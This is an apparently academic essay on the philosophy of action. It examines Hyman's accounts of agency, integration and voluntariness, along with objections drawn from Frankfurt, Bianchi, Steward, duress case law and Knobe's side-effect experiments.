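This reply answers the charge of reduction, but the distinctness view now requires that being guided by a fact, having an aim and having no choice cannot be explained in other terms. If someone could explain guidance by facts in terms of inner states that reliably vary with the facts and control what a creature does, Hyman's definition of knowledge would contain only physical concepts. He may think that no such explanation can succeed, but his definition does not show this, and he has already taken the first step towards one by classing knowledge as an ability.

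His account of desire also undermines an argument for the distinctness view. The frightened cashier and the robber's accomplice can make the same movement and cause the same changes, yet many people would say that only the accomplice acts voluntarily. This seems to show that people who are physically alike can differ in voluntariness. But the two women want different things. If desires are powers, the women have different powers, and since power is one of the physical concepts, they are physically alike only if we leave their desires out of the description.

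Sharon (2016), in *Action, Voluntariness and Consent*, and Haase (2022), in a review in *Mind*, also discuss the book. Mylonaki (2017), reviewing it in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, credits Hyman with reversing the traditional question. Philosophers had asked whether to give a physical, psychological, intellectual or ethical account of human action, whereas Hyman asks how to distinguish the four. But she concludes that his positive proposal "fails by the lights of his own argument".

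Hyman accuses others of using ideas that belong to one aspect of agency to solve problems about another, but he seems to do the same when he explains knowledge as an ability. The best answer is that he objects to giving different problems the same solution, not to using the same concept in several places. Accountancy and astronomy both use arithmetic, but this doesn't make one a branch of the other. If Hyman is right, we can know what powers someone exercised in opening a till and still have to ask whether she had a choice.

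Each pair in the table has at least one clear mismatch, though for intending and having a reason we have to look beyond action to find it. These mismatches refute the most modest reductive claim, that concepts from two families always apply to the same cases.

The mismatches do not rule out all more complicated definitions. If the courts are right about the cashier, her case refutes the definition that accommodated the runner, but someone could propose a longer one. Against such proposals, Hyman has to rely on ideas such as having an aim, which nobody has yet explained to general satisfaction in terms of another family. That failure is a respectable reason to think the concepts are irreducible, but it does not prove that they are.

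We cannot tell from the mismatches or the definitions whether facts of one kind explain facts of another. A future physiologist might explain why the cashier wants to live, why she believes the gun is real and why her hand goes to the till, as Nagel expected physiologists to explain headaches. Hyman could accept this, because "want" and "believe" would still not have physiological meanings, just as "headache" does not.

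## What makes a movement the agent's own

Examples like the wind will not persuade Davidson that human agency is possible without intention. To answer him, Hyman needs cases in which an animal or a person moves without intending to, and he needs to explain what makes the movement the agent's own.

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt contrasts a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The walking spider moves its legs, but when the boy pulls the strings, the movement merely happens to the spider. This looks like the difference between raising one's arm and having somebody else lift it. Most of us recognise the difference at once, without first deciding whether spiders have intentions.

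The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield observed a similar difference in people. He operated on patients with epilepsy while they were awake, and when he touched an electrode to the area of the brain's surface that controls the hand, the hand moved. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he reports that his patients invariably said that he had moved it and they had not. When the current made a patient utter a sound, the patient said that Penfield had pulled it out of him.

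The boy moved the spider's legs from outside, whereas Penfield worked through the patient's own brain, nerves and muscles. So a movement is not a person's own just because her brain produces it. The patients' reports alone cannot establish whose movements they were either, because a spider on strings cannot disown anything, and Landry's patient was wrong about whether he had moved his limb. Davidson would say, correctly, that the patients' movements were not intentional under any description. But if spiders have no intentions, the same is true of the walking spider's movements, even though it does move its legs.

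### Acts as causings

In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) define an action as a causing of an event by an agent. Following von Wright, they call this event the action's "result", so the result of raising an arm is the arm's rising. Earlier defenders of agent causation, such as Roderick Chisholm, held that a person causes her actions. Alvarez and Hyman object, much as Davidson did, that causing the action would then seem to be a further action, which she would also have to cause. On their view, a person who raises her arm causes it to rise but does not cause the action of raising it.

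The mistake is easy to make because the verb "move" has two uses, as in "The curate moved the lectern" and "The lectern moved." Similarly, "a movement of her finger" can mean her moving it, which is her action, or its moving, which she causes.

Alvarez and Hyman count actions by their results. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, the lever's motion and the trap's opening are two events, so she performs two actions. Davidson would say she performs one action with two descriptions. Counting actions by their results gives Alvarez and Hyman an answer to the puzzle about when Davidson's queen kills the king. If she poisons him in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Horsholm on Thursday, she kills him that week, in Denmark, and no more precise answer is correct.

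Alvarez and Hyman argue that a woman can cause her arm to rise even though events in her nervous system also cause it to rise, because the two explanations do not compete. We explain an acid's power to corrode metal by describing the smaller events that occur when it does so, but the acid still corrodes the metal. In the same way, the events in her nerves explain how she is able to raise her arm.

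An agent might raise her arm in an experiment precisely because she wants the bodily events that precede its rising to occur. Those events will already have occurred by the time her arm goes up. Alvarez and Hyman say that she has made sure that they had occurred, but that parts of her body, rather than she, caused them. They are unsure whether to attribute the contraction of her muscles to her or to her parts, and suspect that the boundary between the two is vague.

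Their definition does not specify where to draw this boundary. A heart causes blood to move, so it acts in Hyman's sense, but the person does not pump her own blood. Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, points out that philosophers often treat two problems as one. We contrast what a person does with what happens to her, as when acid burns her skin, and also with what her parts do, as when her bone marrow makes blood cells. She is passive when the acid burns her, but merely inactive while her marrow works. To account for the marrow case, Hyman has to explain when the activity of a person's parts amounts to an act of the person.

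### Universities, swarms and spiders

Hyman begins with institutions because we design them and so don't have to discover how they work. A university can award degrees, which no professor, exam board or administrative office can do. It exercises this power when its parts exercise their different powers together. We don't have to find one part, such as the rector, whose activity is really the university's. Hyman calls this joint working functional integration. He told Bianchi in conversation that the parts' interaction must have the function of serving the whole and enabling its activities.

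Some powers of a group do not depend on integration. A swarm of bees can bend a branch simply because each bee adds its weight. But to find a new home, bees with different jobs must work together. Scouts inspect hollow trees and dance to direct other scouts to the good ones. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm flies there, though most of the bees have never been there before.

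A spider has specialised parts too, such as silk glands and poison glands. But spinning a web, killing prey and mating all require it to respond to its surroundings, and often to a moving target, so its sensory and motor systems have to work together. Hyman suggests that we attribute the movements they produce together to the spider as a whole. This gives the right answers about Frankfurt's spider, whose senses help to steer its legs when it walks but not when the boy pulls the strings.

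For human beings, Hyman widens the criterion to include the systems responsible for intellect and emotion. A movement is a person's own when it results from the integrated operation of her cognitive and motor systems, with her metabolism sustaining both. Walking meets this condition, but a heartbeat does not, and neither do the movements of Penfield's patients. Penfield's electrode activated part of the patient's motor system, but the patient's perception and thought had no influence on what the hand did. On this account, no single organ or faculty makes a movement a person's own, so we do not need a will to explain what does.

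### Acts that nobody intends

Hyman prefers this criterion to intention because people do many things they do not intend. In a 2023 essay that Bianchi quotes, he lists ducking to avoid a blow, adjusting one's posture to keep one's balance, verbal tics such as echolalia (repeating other people's words), talking in one's sleep, and smiling, scowling or crying out with pain.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Davidson could say that someone who ducks intends to avoid the blow, even if she has not planned to. A smile is harder for him to explain. A woman who sees an old friend across the street may smile without thinking and without any purpose, but she smiles because she has recognised him. Tics raise a difficulty for Hyman, since integration is supposed to serve the whole person and echolalia may not serve her. He can answer that her cognitive and motor systems still have this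 function when they fail to fulfil it, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

Buckareff doubts that murmuring in one's sleep is an action. Ordinary speech does not settle the question, since we say that a sleeper called out a name but also that she hiccuped. Hyman has a reason to distinguish the two, because calling out a name draws on her memory and her command of a language. But Buckareff could accept this difference and still deny that either is an action, so examples of sleepers are unlikely to settle the dispute.

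Buckareff's reply about animals is stronger. He suggests that a spider may have a state that plays the functional role of an intention, even if the spider does not represent it as one. A causal theorist could then say that this state makes the spider's movements its own. But the reply depends on what the role includes. If the role is only to steer the legs in response to the senses, the causal theorist has redescribed what Hyman calls the integration of sensory and motor systems. If it includes settling a question after deliberation, spiders probably have no state that plays it.

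Hyman also argues that even if every human act involved an intention, intention would not explain agency. If every human act were selfish, he says, we would not conclude that selfishness makes them acts. This is a good reason not to assume that one concept explains another just because both apply to the same cases. But causal theorists also say that intentions produce and steer our movements, and nobody says that about selfishness in general.

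### Doing sums in silence

Bianchi shares Hyman's aim of explaining human action without appealing to intention, but believes Hyman's criterion fails for thinking. A woman can work through a long calculation in her head without moving her lips or fingers. She is certainly doing something, although her motor system does not seem to be involved.

In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman asked whether running through a tune in one's head is an action, and whether mental arithmetic becomes one when it is part of filling out a tax return. He set these questions aside as too subtle for his definition, so he might apply his criterion only to bodily movements. But the problem it was meant to solve arises for thoughts too. A woman who runs through a tune to see whether she remembers it is doing something, whereas a tune stuck in her head all morning seems to be something that happens to her.

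Another reply is that the motor system does take part in thinking, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The motor system becomes active when people look at a hammer or read the word "hand". When people imagine speaking, they slightly tense the muscles they speak with. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who move slowly, are generally slow to imagine movements too.

Bianchi does not think these findings save the criterion. The motor activity may sometimes be a by-product of thought rather than part of it. Patients with apraxia, who have difficulty planning movements and using objects, do not always have difficulty with concepts, and the idea of a completely paralysed person doing sums is coherent. The experiments also mostly concern thoughts about movements and tools, so they provide little evidence about thoughts of justice or patience.

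The simplest repair is to leave out the motor system and say that a mental act is a person's own when it results from the integrated operation of her cognitive and metabolic systems. Bianchi calls this Weak Integration, and rejects it because it counts too many things as her doing. When someone looks at a red ball, her brain combines the ball's colour and shape into a representation of one object. Her integrated cognitive system does this, but we would not normally say that she does. Hyman could insist that she does it unintentionally. But he recommended his criterion partly because it fits our ordinary thinking better than one based on intention, and his criterion would then lose much of that advantage.

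Emotions are a further problem for the weaker criterion. When a colleague's remark upsets someone, she is passive, but her cognitive system has to take in and interpret the remark before she can be upset, so the criterion implies that she has upset herself. Bianchi thinks Hyman's original criterion has a similar fault. When someone sees a snake, cognitive and motor processes help prepare her body to fight or run, but she does not personally cause these changes.

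Hyman can answer the snake example by saying that integration is necessary for a person's act but not sufficient. A fear response could then be integrated without being something the person does. But he calls integration the mark of human agency, and if it is only a necessary condition, he still has to explain how readying oneself to run from a snake differs from ducking.

### Control from the top

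According to Bianchi, Hyman needs to say which kind of integration matters, and psychology can help. Psychologists use the term "executive functions" for processes that keep information in working memory, suppress distractions and inappropriate responses, and switch between tasks. These processes control others, including perception, memory and movement. On the proposal Bianchi calls Executive Integration, an action is a person's own when it results from her executive system integrating the operations of her other systems.

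He illustrates this with Denis Buehler's example of someone looking for a robin. Executive processes keep a visual representation of a robin active in her working memory, which directs the search. They also activate relevant memories and her ability to shift her eyes, and they screen out distracting noises. Silent arithmetic requires the same functions, since a person doing it has to remember each intermediate result and ignore distractions such as a radio. Knee reflexes and pupil dilation don't require these functions, so the new criterion excludes them.

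Bianchi wants to count most of Hyman's unintended acts as the agent's own. A boxer who ducks has kept track of his opponent, ignored the crowd and suppressed the reflex to close his eyes, all without having to plan or intend the movement. Bianchi says it is an empirical question whether people who talk in their sleep use their executive system.

Bianchi's account of emotional expression is less convincing. He suggests that when someone jumps for joy, executive functions suppress unwanted thoughts and activate the relevant muscles. But people sometimes laugh because these functions have failed. Someone who gets the giggles at a funeral is trying to suppress them, yet on Hyman's view she is still the one laughing. Bianchi must either show that executive functions control the laughter itself or give up one of the examples that made intention seem unnecessary.

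Frankfurt's spider is also harder for Bianchi's theory to explain. Bianchi cites evidence that some birds and crocodilians have something like an executive system, but he does not claim that every animal has one. He compares the system to a board of directors, and says that an anarchist commune, which acts without a board, would need a different account. If spiders have no executive system, they need a different account too. Bianchi thinks his theory is better for distinguishing hierarchical agents from others. But the difference between a walking spider and a spider moved by strings seems to be the same as the difference between a walking woman and one whose legs somebody else is moving, and Hyman's vaguer criterion explained both.

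An executive system that controls everything else may sound like the will under a new name. Bianchi replies that many executive processes are unconscious, that they need not be free, and that the system is a collection of organised parts rather than an inner self. These differences are enough to distinguish executive processes from volitions. An executive process is not a further act that the person performs, so Ryle's regress does not arise. But Bianchi admits that he gives one system a special role, which Hyman had tried to avoid.

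It is less clear that Buckareff has kept intention out. He says that executive processes may underlie intentions without being intentions, and that the same is true of the cognitive and motor processes in Hyman's theory. But he also describes the executive system as setting goals, and uses it to explain why behaviour is directed towards them. A goal of this kind is something the person aims at, not just a biological function like the heart's function of pumping blood, so it belongs to the psychological aspect of agency. If his repair is correct, then, we can explain what it is to cause a change without using psychological concepts, but perhaps not what makes a human being the one who causes it. Buckareff could reasonably reply that by something playing the role of an intention he meant a state that holds a goal in place and steers behaviour towards it.

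### Actions in progress

In *Acts according to Hyman*, Hornsby (2018) questions whether Hyman's conception of acts is compatible with a good account of the progressive tense, as in "she is raising her arm". Stout (2010) also attacks the idea that when an agent acts, what she is doing is causing an event, and quotes Alvarez and Hyman as holding it.

*Actions and Activity* (Hornsby 2012) shows more clearly why the tense matters. Suppose that Sebastian is strolling through Bologna at two in the morning. His stroll is an event, with a beginning and an end. But it is true at two o'clock that he is strolling, whenever he started and however long he goes on. Hornsby points out that we can say there is beer in the fridge without mentioning any particular bottle. In the same way, we can say that Sebastian was strolling without mentioning any particular stroll. She thinks that we leave out the agent's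 role if we mention only events and ignore the agent's activity. While a woman is raising her arm, she is causing its upward movement.

This creates a problem for anyone who identifies acts by their results. If a car hits a woman when she is halfway across a road, she was crossing the road, but she never reached the other side, so her act has no such result. Hyman could truly say that she was causing herself to get across, but "was causing" is also in the progressive, so it relies on the idea we wanted explained. He could mention only the smaller change she did cause, her moving a few metres. But a woman walking only as far as the traffic island would have caused the same change while doing something different.

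The two women intend to go to different places, so intention helps determine what each of them is doing. But this does not show that every unfinished action involves an intention. The sun has no intentions, yet it can be melting a bar of chocolate when a cloud blocks its light. Hyman needs an account of changes in progress that applies to both the women and the sun.

The criterion of integration is less vulnerable to this objection than the definition of an act. The boy might take hold of the strings when the spider is halfway across the floor, so whatever makes the walking the spider's own must be present while it walks. Its senses and muscles do work together during the walk.

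### The power to refrain

Some philosophers replace integration with a two-way power, a power to do something or to refrain from doing it. Acid has only a one-way power, because it must react when it touches the right metal in the right conditions. Bianchi mentions Maria Alvarez's 2013 paper "Agency and Two-Way Powers" as one source of this alternative. Steward (2014) defends a version that includes animals in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*.

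Steward distinguishes agents from mere movers. An agent can move at least part of its body, has some form of subjectivity, and has at least rudimentary states such as wanting, trying or perceiving. It also settles some questions about how its body moves, so its actions are not just the inevitable consequences of what happened earlier. She does not think this requires anything non-physical. For her, agent causation is a whole animal's influence on its own parts, which its neurons and muscles carry out.

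Steward argues that the whole animal makes a difference. When an animal dances, neurons in different regions of its brain have to fire at just the right times. We could trace each firing back to earlier ones, but she thinks this would not explain why the firings fit together so well. On her view, they do because the animal was trying to dance. The trying does not come before the changes in its motor system, because coordinating the parts is part of trying. This is close to functional integration, but she adds that it must remain open at each moment whether the animal will exercise its power.

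The power to refrain accounts for many of the cases. The walking spider can stop, unlike the spider on strings. Penfield's patients could not choose to keep their hands still. A woman doing sums can stop, but she cannot refrain from seeing the ball's redness and roundness as belonging to one object. The power to refrain accounts less well for the unintended acts. People with tics can sometimes hold them back for a while, but a sleeper does not seem able to refrain from murmuring. A defender of two-way powers may therefore have to agree with Buckareff that the sleeper is not acting.

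Determinism poses a larger problem for Steward's account. She thinks that if it were true, an animal's contribution to its movements would be the inevitable result of earlier events, so there would be movers but no agents. Yet even in a deterministic world, a spider that walks would differ from one whose legs are moved by strings. Steward could call this a difference between two kinds of mover, but it is the difference Frankfurt asked us to explain.

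Steward concedes that words like "settle" also have senses compatible with determinism, but she argues that her stronger sense belongs to our concept of agency. She treats this as an empirical claim, supported partly by research on how infants come to understand animals' behaviour, though she does not regard the evidence as conclusive. Even if she is right about the concept, it would not follow that any spider has the power. Someone could instead propose a weaker power to refrain, which a spider has if it would stop when it sensed danger. This weaker power is compatible with determinism, but it adds little to Hyman's idea that the spider's senses and muscles work together.

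An agent can exercise the power to refrain without choosing in any sense that matters to ethics, as a spider does when it stops because a shadow falls on it. Steward also argues that we can raise these questions about agency without mentioning freedom or moral responsibility. The power to refrain does not guarantee that an act is voluntary either. A cashier robbed at gunpoint could keep her hand still and be shot, but most courts would deny that she hands over the money voluntarily.

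## Whether acting voluntarily is an ethical or a psychological matter

A captain caught in a storm throws his cargo overboard to keep the ship from sinking. Like the cashier, he could refuse and take the consequences. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, but that any sensible person would do so to save himself and his crew. He calls such actions mixed, and thinks they are more like voluntary actions than involuntary ones.

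Aristotle has two reasons for saying that a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts more voluntarily than not. The movement of the captain's limbs begins in the captain, who can make it or not, and throwing out the cargo is worth choosing at the time. The first reason concerns the physical aspect of agency, and the second concerns value. Aristotle says that a person is forced without qualification only if he contributes nothing, as when the wind carries him off.

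Aristotle also treats forgiveness as a separate question. We forgive people who do wrong under pressure that no human being could withstand, but he thinks a person should die rather than do certain things. In a play by Euripides, Alcmaeon kills his mother because his father has threatened to curse him if he does not. Aristotle finds it ridiculous to say that this threat forced him.

Perhaps the captain acts voluntarily simply because he chooses what to do and knows what he is doing, and ethics matters only when we decide whether to forgive him. Or perhaps we can't tell whether he acts voluntarily until we have judged whether keeping the cargo was an acceptable alternative. Hyman thinks we need that judgement, so he counts voluntariness as an ethical concept.

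### Voluntary but not intentional

Near the end of *Intention*, Anscombe lists several kinds of things we call voluntary. Some are idle movements, such as fiddling with a pencil. Some are side effects that a person foresees and could prevent by giving up what she is doing, like the wear on the runner's shoes. Others are not the person's own doing at all. Suppose somebody pushes you and you slide down a bank into a group of people. You can say you were pushed, but someone may answer that you didn't shout or try to roll aside, and didn't seem to mind.

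Hyman agrees that people can undergo things voluntarily. But Anscombe adds that every intentional action is voluntary. We may call such an action involuntary when the person regrets having to do it, but she thinks "reluctant" is the more usual word. So she would presumably say that the cashier hands over the money voluntarily but reluctantly.

Narboux (2020), in *Anscombe's Account of Voluntary Action in Intention*, argues that Anscombe considered the voluntary important, even though *Intention* says little about it. Teichmann (2014), in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary*, develops her ideas by arguing that we learn more about the voluntary from a person's actual or possible reasons than from her ability to do otherwise. On this view, voluntariness has more to do with the intellectual aspect of agency than with the physical one. This helps with the person on the bank, since we can ask why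 she didn't roll aside. It helps less with the cashier, who has a very good reason for opening the till whether or not she opens it voluntarily.

Part of the disagreement arises because "voluntary" has more than one sense. Carbonell distinguishes three senses of "voluntary action": activity that the person can control, activity that she does not engage in reluctantly, and activity that nobody has coerced or manipulated her into. The cashier acts voluntarily in the first sense but not in the other two. Hyman is interested in the third sense, so the fact that she controls her hand is no objection to him. But his opponents can still ask whether lack of coercion is part of what makes an action voluntary or only affects whether we blame the person for it.

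### Ignorance and compulsion

Hyman examined the concept in *Voluntariness and Choice* (2013) and again in his book. His definition is negative, requiring only the absence of ignorance and compulsion. It does not require an inner event common to all voluntary acts, so it can apply equally to things people do, things they leave undone and things they undergo.

Hyman holds that someone can lack knowledge without being ignorant. Buckareff describes Hyman's example of a man who believes that he is driving the wrong way down a one-way street, but only because an untrustworthy source told him so. His belief does not amount to knowledge, yet he can hardly excuse himself by saying that he was ignorant. Even someone who is ignorant may not be acting out of ignorance. Aristotle notes that a drunk man may not know what he is doing, but acts because of the drink and not because of his ignorance.

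Compulsion is harder to explain, because it is meant to cover both pushing the cashier's hand and threatening her. When the robber threatens her, she moves her own hand for a reason she understands, so we need to know what the two cases have in common.

### Two frightened witnesses

The English Court of Appeal faced this problem in *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971). In April 1969 two men fought in a pub in Salford, and one of them, Wright, went on trial for wounding the other. The main prosecution witnesses were Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19. A group of men had warned Hudson that if she told on Wright they would "get her and cut her up", and she passed the warning on to Taylor. At court, Hudson and Taylor saw one of the group, Farrell, in the gallery. Both failed to identify Wright, and the court acquitted him.

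At their own trial for perjury, Hudson and Taylor admitted that they had lied and pleaded duress. The trial judge told the jury that the two could not use this defence, because nobody could have carried out the threat there and then, in a courtroom with police present. The jury convicted them. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the threat might have been just as compelling if the men could carry it out in the streets of Salford that night. It held only that the judge should have let the jury consider duress, and did not decide whether the two had acted under it.

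Lord Justice Widgery, who prepared the judgment, wrote that duress is a defence when threats of death or serious injury have overborne a person's will, so that the crime is "no longer the voluntary act of the accused". His position, which most judges share, is hard to apply to these two witnesses, who said that they had decided to lie and that seeing Farrell strengthened their resolve. Widgery himself says that a threatened person "must make up his mind" whether to commit the crime, but in the same sentence he speaks of threats "sufficient to destroy his will", which would leave the person unable to make up his mind.

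Other jurists think a threatened person still chooses. According to one passage in the House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975), a man who said he had helped a group of killers out of fear would have intended to aid them however reluctant he was. This describes a threatened person's state of mind much better than the idea of a destroyed will. But, as Patterson reports in Jotwell, Hyman points out that it may seem to undermine the defence of duress altogether. If Hudson and Taylor lied intentionally and voluntarily, we need another explanation of why they might deserve to be acquitted.

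### Weighing the threat against the sacrifice

Hyman thinks each side is partly right. The threatened person can refuse, but it doesn't follow that she acts voluntarily if she gives in. Carbonell explains that Hyman distinguishes a theoretical idea of choice, which covers every alternative a person is able to take, from a practical one, which covers only alternatives that meet some standard of eligibility. When the threatened person says "I had no choice", she means it in the practical sense. Similarly, a tin of dog food in the house doesn't make a guest wrong to complain that there is nothing to eat.

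To decide whether someone had a choice in the practical sense, Hyman weighs the severity of the threat against the value of what she sacrifices by giving way. The cashier can save her life by handing over the contents of a till, so she has no real choice. If the robber orders her to shoot a customer instead, she has a choice, though a terrible one. She also has a choice if he threatens only to break her phone unless she opens the till. She might be equally frightened when told to open the till to save her life and when told to shoot the customer, so the strength of her fear can't explain why we judge these cases differently. We have to compare the value of her life with the value of the money or the customer's life.

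Weighing the threat against the sacrifice also explains parts of the law that the idea of an overborne will does not. Widgery says that duress is a defence to every crime except possibly treason and murder. Murder is an obvious exception if we weigh the two, because the accused sacrifices somebody's life. The idea of an overborne will doesn't explain the exception, because a threat should be able to destroy the will as easily when the crime is murder as when it is perjury. The Court of Appeal also held that the accused may lose the defence by failing to take an opportunity to escape the threat, such as going to the police, but only if that opportunity was reasonably open to her. The jury should consider her age, her circumstances and the risks, so it has to judge what we can reasonably ask of a frightened 17-year-old as well as what went on in her mind.

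Even so, Hyman's test is partly psychological, since the cashier's mistaken belief about the toy gun can be enough to stop her acting voluntarily. It is hard to construct a pair of duress cases in which two people have exactly the same beliefs, desires and intentions, but only one acts voluntarily by his test. If both believe that they face the same threat and must make the same sacrifice to escape it, the test seems to give the same result for both.

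This does not make voluntariness a psychological concept, though. Two identical exam scripts deserve the same mark, but we cannot define a good answer just by listing the words on the page, because we also need a standard for judging them. Similarly, whether the cashier acts voluntarily may depend entirely on facts about her mind and situation, but we still need a standard of value to decide which of those facts leave her without a choice.

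Aristotle's captain raises a difficulty for this test. If a great danger and a small sacrifice are enough to show that an action isn't voluntary, the captain doesn't throw out his cargo voluntarily. But then a patient with a deadly illness doesn't take nasty medicine voluntarily either, which seems wrong. Hyman distinguishes compulsion from necessity, so he could say that the storm and the illness make an action necessary without compelling anyone. He would then have to explain why the gun compels the cashier but the storm doesn't compel the captain, even if both men stand to lose the same things.

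The obvious explanation is that the robber wrongs the cashier, whereas a storm cannot wrong anybody. Patterson suggests something similar in Jotwell when he says that in duress we really care about the impropriety of the threat. This would make voluntariness even more of an ethical matter. But it differs from weighing, since an improper threat may be trivial, and a bank may be within its rights when it threatens to call in a loan and ruin a family.

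### Could ethics come in only with the excuse?

Hyman's opponents can argue more simply that the cashier hands over the money voluntarily, because she knows what she is doing and chooses to do it, and that we excuse her because nobody could fairly expect her to be shot to protect the money. On this account, ethics determines whether we excuse her, but not whether she acts voluntarily. This account fits Aristotle's view that we can forgive people for things they do more or less voluntarily.

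Maria Alvarez defends the first part of it in a 2016 symposium on Hyman's book in the journal *Jurisprudence*. Carbonell reports that, on Alvarez's "Literal Choice View", an act is voluntary if it is due to choice in the literal sense. It is enough that the agent could have not done it, and that whether she did it was within her control. Erasmus Mayr, Patterson and Sharon also contributed to the symposium. Hyman's response, "Voluntariness and Intention", again uses the distinction between theoretical and practical choice.

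Alvarez's view has an advantage. If we say that the cashier's act was not voluntary *because* we could not fairly expect her to refuse, it seems unhelpful to add that we excuse her *because* her act was not voluntary. The unfairness of expecting her to refuse already seems to explain why we excuse her, so Hyman's concept of voluntariness may seem to add nothing.

But people can act under duress even when they do nothing wrong. Suppose the robber makes the cashier hand over her own purse at gunpoint as she leaves work. She needs no excuse, but we would still deny that she gave it voluntarily, and the purse does not become his. A signature on a contract can fail to bind someone for the same reason. Hyman can explain both why duress excuses wrongdoing and why it invalidates a gift by saying that the person had no choice in the practical sense. Alvarez can say that threats excuse wrongdoing and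 also invalidate consent, but she then has to explain why the same threats do both. If she explains this by weighing the threat against what the person gives up, she accepts most of Hyman's account and disagrees mainly about what to call it.

Voluntary activity can't be defined as whatever a person validly consents to, either. Hyman observes that most voluntary activity doesn't involve consent, since someone who decides to go for a walk doesn't have to agree to her own decision. Still, threats often undermine both voluntariness and valid consent.

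Patterson's *Rethinking Duress* (2016) applies Hyman's account to economic duress, in which one side uses financial pressure to get the other to agree to something. Patterson accepts that duress stops an act from being voluntary, but thinks the law may sometimes have reason not to allow duress as a defence. If he is right, saying that someone did not act voluntarily is different from saying that the law should excuse her.

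Carbonell argues that deception can have the same effect as a threat. In one example, Elizabeth refuses to give money to a charity unless its representative assures her that none of it will finance child exploitation. He gives the assurance, but he is lying. Carbonell says she donates the money intentionally but not voluntarily, because the lie corrupted the deliberation that led her to agree.

Unlike the duress cases, this example might show that voluntariness cannot be defined in terms of the agent's own psychology. Suppose that another representative gives Elizabeth the same false assurance but sincerely believes it. Elizabeth's beliefs, desires and intentions are the same as before. If only the liar prevents her from donating voluntarily, no such definition can succeed. Carbonell's emphasis on purposeful manipulation suggests that only the liar does, but it is not clear that we should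 accept this. We could say instead that the liar wrongs Elizabeth but that her gift is equally voluntary in both cases. Or we could say that in both cases she finances exploitation out of ignorance, and so does not do *that* voluntarily.

### What criminal lawyers mean by a voluntary act

Criminal lawyers often say that nobody should be convicted of a crime unless they have performed a voluntary act. By "voluntary" they usually mean something closer to Alvarez's notion than to Hyman's. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American criminal codes, bases liability on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically capable of doing. Convulsions are not voluntary acts, but obeying a threat can be one, and duress is a separate defence. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* (2009) explains that this kind of involuntariness is a more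 basic failure of agency than acting under a threat.

Theorists disagree about what makes an act voluntary in this sense. Moore, following Austin's account of volitions, holds that a volition must cause the bodily movement. H. L. A. Hart rejected that theory in "Acts of Will and Responsibility", partly because people hardly ever want to contract their muscles and usually do not know which muscles they are using. He suggested that a movement is involuntary when it is not part of anything the agent takes herself to be doing. Both proposals make voluntariness depend on the agent's mind, not on how much we could reasonably ask of her.

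In *Defence of a Basic Voluntary Act Requirement in Criminal Law*, Child (2020) thinks lawyers don't need to settle this dispute. He requires only that the accused voluntarily moved her body or voluntarily omitted to move it, and treats voluntariness as the mental part of this requirement. If Lucy kills someone by dangerous driving, we begin with the movements of her arms and legs. Once we know these were voluntary, we can ask about her state of mind, the circumstances and the results.

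The act requirement does not fit the law neatly, because many crimes consist of possessing something, which is a state and not an act. *Rethinking the Act Requirement* (Husak 2007) cites a count of more than 150 possession offences in New York State alone. The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act if someone knowingly acquired the thing, or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. Husak objects that he has not been continuously performing acts of possession on every sock in his drawer since he bought it.

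A driver who kills pedestrians during an epileptic seizure raises a different problem. The seizure is involuntary, but we may want to hold him responsible because he failed to take his medication. To do this under the Code, we have to say that his conduct "includes" something he did or omitted earlier, in another place. Husak thinks we would do better to ask whether the accused had control over what happened. On his view, people aren't responsible for states of affairs they could not prevent.

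Control explains the socks and the seizure better than bodily movement does. But the cashier controls whether the robber gets the money, and Hudson and Taylor controlled what they said in court. If control were all that mattered, the law would have no reason to excuse them. *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* proposes instead that someone deserves punishment only for what she does, in a broad sense, as a practically rational agent. The cashier meets that condition too, since she opens the till for a good reason. So "voluntary" has a useful sense that involves no ethical judgement, but we still need something else to deal with duress, whether we call it an excuse or, like Hyman, the lack of a real choice.

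### The chairman who didn't care

Experiments suggest that moral judgements also influence whether people call an action intentional. This is a problem for Hyman if he wants to separate intention, as a psychological concept, from the ethical aspect of agency.

Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who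 read about the help said that he helped it intentionally.

Knobe found a similar pattern with 42 people who read about an army lieutenant sending his squad to the top of a hill. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said that the lieutenant put them there intentionally, but when it took soldiers out of danger, only 30% said that he intended to do that. The original experiments were small, but Richard Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the chairman study with nearly 8,000 people in many countries for *Many Labs 2* and found an even larger difference.

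So the finding is reliable, but its meaning is not obvious. Anscombe would call the harm voluntary but not intentional, because the chairman foresees it without aiming at it. She would say the same about the help, yet most people call only the harm intentional. Knobe suggests that moral considerations help determine when people apply the concept of intentional action. If so, a purely psychological account of what "intentionally" means in ordinary speech will fail.

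Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004) proposed that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. Saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally, even if strictly true, would suggest that he was not to blame. On this explanation, the experiment shows what people want to convey rather than what makes an action intentional.

Another explanation does not involve morality. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Edouard Machery (2008) told people about a man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one story, he is told that it now costs a dollar more, and in another, that it comes with a free commemorative cup. Both times he says he doesn't care. Nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally. There is nothing wrong with paying a dollar. Machery thinks that people see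 both the dollar and the harm to the environment as costs that someone accepts to get what he wants. Someone who accepts a cost has normally considered it in a way that he need not consider a welcome extra, so this explanation is largely psychological.

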